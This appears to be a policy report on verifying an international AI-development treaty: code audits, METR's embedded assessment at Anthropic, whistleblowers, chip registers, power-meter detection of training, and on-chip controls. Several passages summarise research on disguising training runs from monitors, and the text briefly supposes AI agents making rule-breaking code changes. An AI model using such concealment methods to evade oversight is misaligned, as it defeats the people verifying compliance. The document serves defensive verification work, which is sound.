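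For a training run, inspectors must confirm that they are reading the code that ran. Each version of the code in a repository has its own digital fingerprint. If the job record includes that fingerprint, an inspector can recalculate it from the code under review and check that the two match. The settings matter as much as the code, because training software often contains dozens of methods and a settings file switches on a few of them. An inspector who read only the code might report a banned method that the developer never used, or miss settings that turn an approved method into something else.

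Reading all of a company's software would be slow and would expose much that is irrelevant. Matthew Mittelsteadt considered this problem in a 2021 CSET brief on verifying limits on military AI. He suggested that inspectors examine only the software in "verification zones", the parts of a weapon that AI must not control. Anti-tampering techniques would then protect the approved code from later changes.

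For an AI developer, the inspection zone would include everything that can affect a training run, but the website, billing system and customers' data would stay closed to inspectors. This boundary is harder to maintain than one in a weapon because an agent can move code between folders in seconds. Inspectors would have to start from the training run and trace every file it used, wherever the developer had stored it.

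### How many changes to read

Suppose that AI agents at a large developer made 10,000 changes to training code in a year and that 20 of them broke the rules. If inspectors pick 500 changes at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of missing any given violation. The chance that they miss all 20 is about 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so they have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95 per cent, they would have to read about 1,390 changes, which would take nearly 700 hours at half an hour each.

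The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. But the engineer in the example couldn't explain the agent's change, and an outside reviewer may not be able to either.

| Violations among 10,000 changes | Chance that a reviewer recognises one | Chance of finding at least one in 500 | Changes to read for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 per cent | 64 per cent | about 1,390 |
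| 20 | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | about 2,780 |
| 1 | 100 per cent | 5 per cent | 9,500 |
| 1 | 50 per cent | 2.5 per cent | impossible; reading all 10,000 gives 50 per cent |

A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Two people who each recognise half of the violations will then together recognise three quarters, which raises the 40 per cent to 53 per cent. A second review adds nothing if both reviewers miss the same half because nobody on the team understands that kind of method.

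The audit body can measure how well reviewers detect violations by planting known ones in a practice set. If reviewers recognise 22 out of 40, their true detection rate is probably between 40 and 70 per cent. Their rate in real audits may be lower, since a developer that wants to hide a violation will work harder to hide it than an examiner does.

Random sampling works well against a developer that breaks the rules routinely but is nearly useless against one that breaks them once, and a single violation could be serious. Inspectors would therefore have to choose most of the sample deliberately, starting with changes that had large effects, very quick approvals or unexplained computing use. If the 500 most suspicious changes had an 80 per cent chance of including the single violation, and reviewers recognised half of the violations they read, the chance of finding it would be 40 per cent,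 compared with 2.5 per cent under random sampling. Part of the sample should still be random, because developers will learn what inspectors look for.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduced METR's summary of the data, which included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, spending on AI agents, headcount, the volume of code changes and the company's view of which employees had produced which advances. METR also held about fifteen interviews. The two sides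 agreed on the topics in advance and left out the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information.

To measure acceleration, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its researchers.

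METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reported that METR was sure faster growth in computing was not the cause. This contradicts the critics whom Dean Ball cited. METR was much less sure about the future. It saw nothing that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

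Given these numbers, a limit on the speed of progress would be hard to enforce. If a treaty barred developers from more than doubling their rate of progress, Anthropic's figure of 1.9 would be just inside the limit, but the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes both compliance and a clear violation. Even with access it called unprecedented, METR could not have determined whether Anthropic had complied.

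The assessment did succeed in comparing Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public risk report Anthropic released in August described a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In its private report, the company gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

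None of this makes the public statement false. But the non-profit METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated the overall acceleration. A treaty inspector who could read only the public report would have missed both points.

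### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

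Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that worry METR. Brinsa complains that the public received a conclusion without the evidence for it.

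McCandlish's argument is convincing for training methods but weaker for overall rates, because a competitor can't copy a growth rate. It also justifies keeping the evidence from the public, but not from a second team of qualified auditors bound by the same duty of confidentiality. The newsletter thezvi endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which would give the full report to people who could compel answers, without making all of it public.

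Consent also had advantages. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR met its staff often, collected data for them and did some of the analysis. Inspectors with a legal order might get the same files and far less help understanding them. But a treaty audit can't depend on the goodwill of the company under suspicion, or on data its employees selected. The inspectors would need the right to enter, extract the data themselves and record every refusal. They would also need to give the audit body an uncensored report, and a second team there could repeat the most important calculations.

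### Protecting trade secrets

The evidence that auditors most need is often what a developer most wants to hide. One sentence might be enough to describe the method behind the 20 per cent saving, for example. Supervised reading rooms and a ban on copying prevent the theft of files, but they do little to stop an inspector from remembering that sentence after leaving the building.

The audit body could limit what each inspector learns by having one check the approvals, another the computing records and a third the method itself, so that only the third would know how the method worked. Inspectors could also declare their financial interests and agree not to work for another developer for some years. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules for outside assessors. A long ban would make it harder to recruit inspectors,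 because other developers want to hire the people who can understand the code.

Anthropic's current terms for METR (separate from those for the November report) suggest where a treaty would have to go further. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. The first two exclusions would cause a treaty audit few problems, but the third would be serious. The transformer was a new architecture, and if a treaty restricted discoveries of that kind, inspectors who couldn't look at architecture might miss them.

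Redactions need independent review because readers can't judge a dispute over text they can't see. Anthropic, for example, lets METR publicly dispute a redaction, but without revealing the text. A small panel with access to the redacted and unredacted versions could decide within ten days whether a redaction falls into a category that the treaty permits. For a figure such as chip-hours, the panel could allow a range instead of the exact number.

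### Embedded auditors

If auditors visit only every three months, a developer has time to prepare for each visit. An embedded auditor works in the building, attends meetings and can notice when a project changes its name. Under Article IX of the MIRI draft, the audit body could station auditors at selected high-risk organisations, including those that used to do AI research and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

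The voluntary version began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded outside evaluators and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that the team's six members have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

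OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November and gave each a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

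According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's pilot of embedded evaluations falls well short of Altman's pledge, since the projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a fair point about a pilot, but a treaty would have to supply the missing standards.

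| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | A treaty audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Anthropic | OpenAI | The audit body; the state may object to individuals |
| Access to records | Similar to the company's risk teams, without architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Everything that can affect a training run |
| Access to staff | Staff may talk freely | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Anyone, without a manager present |
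| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | No veto; a panel decides on redactions |

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But bank inspectors work for the government and have legal powers, while METR's staff are there at the company's invitation. Even legal powers don't guarantee that problems get fixed in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, American supervisors had already seen many of its problems and had 31 unresolved warnings on file about its risk management.

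Auditors who spend years in one company may also come to share the company's point of view. They eat with its engineers, depend on them for explanations and may hope for a job there. The audit body could move auditors to another developer every year or two, but it would then lose the use of their knowledge of the first developer's code.

### Interviews

Staff can explain what the records leave out. An inspector might ask the engineer who approved the 20 per cent change why the agent tried it and who else knows about it. Inspectors should use the records to choose whom to interview, question each person separately and ask some of them about work that doesn't appear in the declaration.

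Interviews are a much weaker way to measure the speed of research. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. Participants in an earlier METR survey, published in May (METR, 2026), reported working three times as fast with AI tools but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew about earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

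Chance also limits what interviews can reveal. If 5 of a company's 200 engineers know about a hidden project and inspectors interview 40 at random, they have about a 68 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If each of the five has only a one in five chance of admitting it when interviewed, the chance that anyone does so falls below 20 per cent. Random selection does help protect those who talk, because a manager who sees 40 people go into the interview room can't tell which of them did.

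OpenAI's rules remove much of that protection. Apollo Research's assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without OpenAI's approval, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The assessors may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Requiring confirmation guards against rumours, and Apollo Research may disclose that OpenAI refused to give it. But an employee who wanted to report a hidden project would have to alert the people hiding it first.

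### Whistleblowers and asylum

An employee who reports a violation without being asked can point inspectors to the one change in 10,000 that their sample would miss. But the employee may lose their job, shares worth millions and the chance to work in the industry again. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during a safety project with outsiders. The researchers have since criticised OpenAI's terms for assessors. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor.

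Existing American laws protect only some of the people who might report a violation. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who merges training code. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Neither law was written for reports to an international body. A treaty would therefore have to require each member to change its law so that employees could contact the audit body directly, even if they had signed confidentiality agreements.

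Whistleblowers face far greater risk where the state itself is hiding the research, and may be charged with espionage even in a democracy. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him in Rome. Treaty members could promise people in his position asylum, along with new identities and visas for close relatives.

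Defectors have exposed programmes that inspectors could not see. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a biological weapons programme much larger than Western governments had suspected. But asylum gives people a reason to invent a story. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany, made up mobile biological weapons laboratories that the United States cited in its case for war in 2003. An informant's report should therefore start an inspection but never be the only proof of a violation. The audit body should also grant protection before it knows whether the report is useful, so that informants gain nothing by exaggerating.

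Asylum is of little use to people who can't leave or whose families can't. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. By early March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms, none of them abroad. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles to hide, so the refusals were evidence of fear rather than guilt. The same fear would keep researchers silent in a state that did have a secret laboratory, so inspectors there could not treat a lack of informants as a sign of compliance.

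## Using computing hardware as a second check

Inspectors who can't rely on a developer's logs or staff can still count its chips and measure the electricity they use. Chips are easier to track than training methods, which can be emailed across borders, because chips must be made, shipped, installed and cooled. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and developers train frontier models on thousands of such chips.

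Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors at their core. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. An audit body could therefore track most new chips from the factory, although it would also have to monitor the separate supply chain China is developing.

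Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 58,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

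Counting a developer's chips gives inspectors an upper limit on how much AI work the developer can have done, which they can compare with the declaration. The count doesn't reveal what the developer is researching.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. Developers must declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and let inspectors monitor them, while smaller runs need no approval. Existing models may receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. The draft allows this because 50 to 100 models were already above the main limit by mid-2025, and nobody can recall the ones whose weights are public.

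In the website version, *Article IV* gives the audit body 30 days to respond to a declared run. The body can extend this deadline, but if it doesn't respond in time, the run counts as approved. It can also demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

The draft requires any connected set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. It sets the limit there because a hidden cluster of that size would need years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, although it could pass the monitoring line at 10²² FLOP within weeks. If each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of this, 16 chips do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They would pass the monitoring line in about 18 days and reach the ban in about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they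 assume 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which the chip does about twice as fast.

These limits apply to single training runs, so they do not cover most research. The agent's trials for the 20 per cent saving used 2,000 chip-hours, or about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP at the same rate. Even in a single run, that would be below the monitoring threshold. Sixteen chips in an undeclared office could finish the work in just over five days.

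### Chip registers

A register lists who owns each AI chip and where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates registers as highly feasible and estimates that states could set them up in less than a year. New chips are easier to register because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

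The MIRI draft would give states 120 days to register their clusters and would require an update at least every 90 days. Owners would have to announce a transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap.

Inspectors can check a register by sampling. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips registered at a site are missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers has a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one gap. Sampling can't find chips that were never registered. To find those, AI Frontiers suggests comparing manufacturers' production and sales records with what states declare. This works well for large discrepancies, but an error of 1 per cent in the records for a million chips would leave 10,000 unexplained, enough for 625 clusters of 16.

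A register would show a rival how many chips a state has and where they are. A Chinese register would also have to include smuggled chips, which would show Washington where its export controls had failed. The audit body could publish only totals, but its American and Chinese inspectors would still need the addresses.

### Declared clusters

Once inspectors have counted the chips, they have to make sure nobody moves them. They can do this with existing technology, using cameras, seals and guarded exits. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites. Scher and Thiergart estimated that states could arrange joint monitoring of data-centre entrances in under two years.

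The MIRI draft would make chips easier to monitor by concentrating them in fewer places. For example, every cluster might have to be somewhere inspectors can reach within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The audit body could also ask a state to merge sites if there were too many to monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

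Concentrated chips are also easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because it discourages cheating, but a government that fears an attack may see the sites as targets. At sensitive sites such as military and intelligence data centres, the draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors, so a state that wanted to hide research would have a reason to move it there.

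Small clusters may also matter more in future. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, a state could combine sites that look harmless separately, and inspectors would have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

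### Power and network measurements

Inspectors who know where the chips are can try to work out from outside what the chips are doing. Training produces a recognisable cycle, repeated about once a second, in which the chips calculate at full power and then exchange results at lower power. Serving customers produces an irregular load because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's supply could detect this rhythm. In its simulations, a meter taking two readings per second detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them. It raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute windows, or about three a day at each site. Combining a whole day's readings reduced false alarms to 0.1 per cent of days at each site, or one every ten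 days across 100 sites.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle worked, concealing up to 73 per cent of the five-minute windows, but over a day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small training experiments, hiding a run also took 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real data centre with many chips, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

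A sensor closer to the chip gives a more detailed signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings per second. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The hardest to detect mixed small updates to a model with ordinary inference. The software detected it in 48 to 88 per cent of recordings, or at least 98 per cent after the researchers added a rule to detect the brief drop in power during an update.

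Chips also report their own power use, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy on nine types of Nvidia chip. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs. The method needs no extra sensor, but an operator who controls the software can fake the readings or replay old ones. Inspectors could therefore use it against a hostile state only if the chips protected the readings from tampering.

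These experiments make power measurement look more promising than it did in 2024, when Scher and Thiergart feared that a state could disguise training as inference by slowing the training by perhaps 20 per cent. But a determined state might be willing to pay for twice the computing, and it would have more time to invent disguises than the researchers had.

The closer the sensor is to the chip, the more a rival might learn. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's architecture and weights, and even users' text. A slow meter on the building's power supply reveals far less, mainly how busy the site is, so it would be easier for both governments to accept.

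Network limits could hinder training across many chips while still letting them run chatbots. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of about 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. An outside link of one gigabit per second could send tens of millions of word fragments every second, plenty for a chatbot. But one training update for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes and would take about 27 minutes to send. Ordinary training exchanges such an update about once a second.

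Existing network equipment could impose this limit, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But it would hamper services that handle images or video, and developers might find training methods that exchange less data. A single group could also still train models by itself. At the rate used above, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months.

Inspectors could record traffic as well as limit it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this at the link between a data centre and the outside world, giving inspectors raw evidence to compare with the operator's declaration. This method doesn't address undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses devices that would intercept the data passing between chips. These would show much more, but the data could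 include a company's code and model, so both sides would have to examine every device before trusting it. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared job.

### Rerunning declared work

For stronger evidence, inspectors can repeat part of a declared job. The developer saves the code, data, settings and regular copies of the model's weights. Inspectors then choose one saved copy, rerun the calculation from there and check whether it produces the next copy.

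Suppose a run lasted 30 days and the developer saved a copy every hour, dividing the run into 720 stretches. Rerunning 14 of them would take about 2 per cent of the original computing. If the developer had falsified a fifth of the stretches, inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one falsified stretch. If it had falsified only one, the chance would be 2 per cent.

A matching result still wouldn't account for all the chips, because a developer could run an honest job and understate how efficiently it ran. If 10,000 chips worked at 40 per cent of their maximum speed and the developer declared 30 per cent, 2,500 of them would be free for other work and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. Baker and colleagues therefore want better estimates of how fast a job should run and how much power it should use. They also want tests for code written specifically to fool a rerun. Parallel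 chips can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat could exploit.

The rerun must happen on computers that neither government can secretly control. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center", which would run private calculations and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the job matched its declaration. For example, each side could take some of the chips apart before the other knew which ones would be installed.

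Nobody has built such a data centre, and Scher and Thiergart called it "a tall order". Harack and colleagues concluded that states can't reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. That estimate assumes governments start the effort, and an agreement signed next year couldn't rely on such verification.

If the data centre worked as intended, a rival would learn almost nothing beyond a yes or no, but a leak could give the rival the code, the data and the weights together. That makes this the most dangerous of the external checks for a developer's secrets. The parties could start with old models, whose theft would matter less, and move on to current ones after several years without a leak.

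### On-chip controls

A chip could record its work, block unlicensed jobs or show where it is. To show its location, it would reply to a signal from a server at a known place and sign the reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives ten milliseconds after the server sends its signal must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the key, since another machine can then reply from somewhere else.

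In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected location checks to take two to four years to develop. A separate security processor might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. It would be sealed into the same box as the AI chip, and opening the box would destroy the chip. A year later, Scher and colleagues still expected secure on-chip controls to take two to five more years and knew of no significant progress in the meantime.

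Baker and colleagues consider on-chip controls potentially the most precise kind of check, because they can record exactly what a chip does. But the supplier could build in a backdoor to bypass them, and states might have to replace chips that are too insecure. With a sound design, the chips could send inspectors very little information, but a flawed design might let a rival read everything on them.

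A control that can block a job can also shut down a country's data centres. In the paper version of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. China would be wary of American hardware that could be disabled this way. In July 2025 its Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the company's H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through chips. This would reduce the risk of a hostile shutdown, but it would also let a state block enforcement against itself by withholding approval.

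Baker and colleagues combine on-chip controls, network devices and power sensors with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They hope that each of the six layers could eventually verify compliance by itself. States could use the human layers now, but the technical ones need much more development and testing by people trying to defeat them. AI Frontiers argues that governments needn't wait, because inspectors with full access to laboratories could do most of the verification. This is plausible for declared laboratories if both governments are willing to let inspectors see their companies' secrets.

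### How better algorithms weaken the limits

Even perfect measurements would become less useful as the computing needed for a given capability falls. If it fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP (10²⁴ ÷ 3³) after three years. A developer would still have to declare the run, but the ban would no longer cover it. If it fell sixfold each year, the same result would take about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the monitoring threshold.

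| Years from now | FLOP needed, falling threefold a year | Time on 16 H100s | FLOP needed, falling sixfold a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 201 days | 2.8 × 10²² | 50 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 days |

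The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. That interval means the computing needed fell by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, so the sixfold column is a pessimistic case just outside their range. Their data end before AI systems did much of the research, and automation could have raised the rate since. But the limits might last longer than the table suggests, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

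If training efficiency tripled each year, the parties would have to lower the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about half of one after three years to keep the same protection. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible lower limit, but that reduction would offset less than eight months of progress. They accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They also doubt that monitoring those computers would be possible or right, so their draft restricts research into more efficient training as well.

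### Research that looks like ordinary use

The biggest gap in hardware verification is in monitoring inference, which AI agents use for much of their research. An agent that designs a training method can run on the same chips that serve customers, and its power use and network traffic may look the same as those of customer workloads. The power experiments don't address this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp put all inference in one category, as did Rahman and Tajdari. Kimpson and colleagues treat inference as harmless and use their meter to distinguish training from it, so a data centre full of research agents would pass their check.

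The cluster limit doesn't close the gap either. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold 1,280. A developer could therefore run a copy of a very large model, and with it a small team of research agents, on a cluster it didn't have to declare.

A commentary in AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors at declared sites monitor how much computing a company gives to its internal inference and examine the largest jobs. The inspectors could also limit how long agents work without people. This is a sensible start, but nobody has tested it, and it depends on the company labelling its internal work correctly. A developer could avoid the monitoring by setting up a subsidiary that bought access like any other customer. Examining only the largest jobs would also miss an agent that found good ideas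 using little computing.

Inspectors could avoid relying on those labels by sampling all inference, including customers' jobs. If 3 per cent of the jobs were secret research, a random sample of 100 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But inspectors would then have to recognise it. Universities and software companies also use AI to write training code, and one request to speed up a calculation may not show its purpose. Inspectors would need to follow a series of requests, which could mean reading customers' private conversations.

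An AI system could read the sample and report only suspicious cases. Many companies already monitor inference for attempts to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues don't know whether that monitoring is comprehensive or whether it would remain reliable as models became more capable.

Sampling also works only if inspectors know everywhere a model runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, which inspectors would then watch closely. This could work for a new model that the developer has never released, but not for the many capable models whose weights anyone can download.

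Power meters could still help indirectly, because research agents eventually have to test their ideas. If a data centre's operator claims that it only serves customers, but the meters show frequent short bursts of training, inspectors have a reason to ask for the job records. The meters would still miss tests on a few chips.

*Article VII* of the MIRI draft's website version requires owners to switch off their chips if the available checks can't show that the chips are free of prohibited work. A shutdown is easy to verify and might be acceptable for a few suspicious clusters. But if the treaty also prohibited AI-led research, the same rule could shut down data centres that serve millions of customers, because inspectors can't yet distinguish that research from customer use. Governments would be more likely to accept a duty to declare internal inference, with inspectors checking a sample of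 the jobs.

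## Staff, equipment and money

Most of these checks need trained people on site, and several also need equipment that nobody has built. The size of the workforce depends mainly on how many sites inspectors watch and whether they stay there day and night.

### Skills

National authorities and the audit body would hire many of the same specialists but give them different work.

| Specialists | National authority | Audit body |
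|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | Question the figures in developers' reports | Read training code on site |
| Hardware specialists | Keep the chip register | Count chips and check seals and sensors |
| Security specialists | Protect the secrets that developers report | Look for tampering with inspection equipment |
| Data analysts | Follow trends at each developer | Compare declarations with job records and power data |
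| Interviewers | Investigate suspected offences | Question staff under rules both sides accept |
| Lawyers | Issue orders and bring cases | Settle disputes over access and redactions |
| Translators | A few | Some in every team |

The machine-learning engineers would be the hardest to find. An ordinary programmer can check who approved a change to training code, but judging whether it really saves 20 per cent takes someone who has trained large models. The interpreters would need technical knowledge too. In AI, "distillation" means training one model on another's output, and an interpreter who knew only the chemical meaning could misunderstand an engineer's answer. Interpreters would also need the same vetting as the engineers, because they would hear the same information.

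### Counting the researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the 2,708 contributors credited on six models: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. They then nearly doubled that total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail for a count.

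The estimate is rough. 42 per cent of the names come from Gemini's list, so the total depends heavily on how generously one company gives credit. Scher and colleagues also think that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, but their main evidence is David Luan's estimate of fewer than 150. Their broadest group of researchers is the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, many of whom will never work on a frontier model.

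One count of the hardware workforce, based on the total staff of ten companies including TSMC, Nvidia and Huawei, came to 896,000. That figure includes every employee, and the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand.

Automated research makes all these figures less useful. If a secret project needs the work of 200 researchers and AI agents do 90 per cent of it, only 20 people are needed. An intelligence service that would notice 200 specialists disappearing from conferences could easily miss 20.

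A developer's headcount is also a poor guide to how many auditors it needs. In the earlier example, inspectors had to read about 1,390 of a developer's 10,000 changes to have a good chance of finding at least one of 20 violations. If the developer hired no one but used agents to raise the total to 100,000 changes, with the same 20 violations, inspectors would have to read about 13,900. At half an hour each, that is nearly 7,000 hours, or a year's work for four people. The audit body should therefore assign auditors according to the number of changes and their effects.

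### What existing bodies have

The IAEA has around 2,500 employees, 350 inspectors and a budget of €384 million, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. The staff and budget figures cover the whole agency, which also promotes nuclear power and medicine. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 40 days each.

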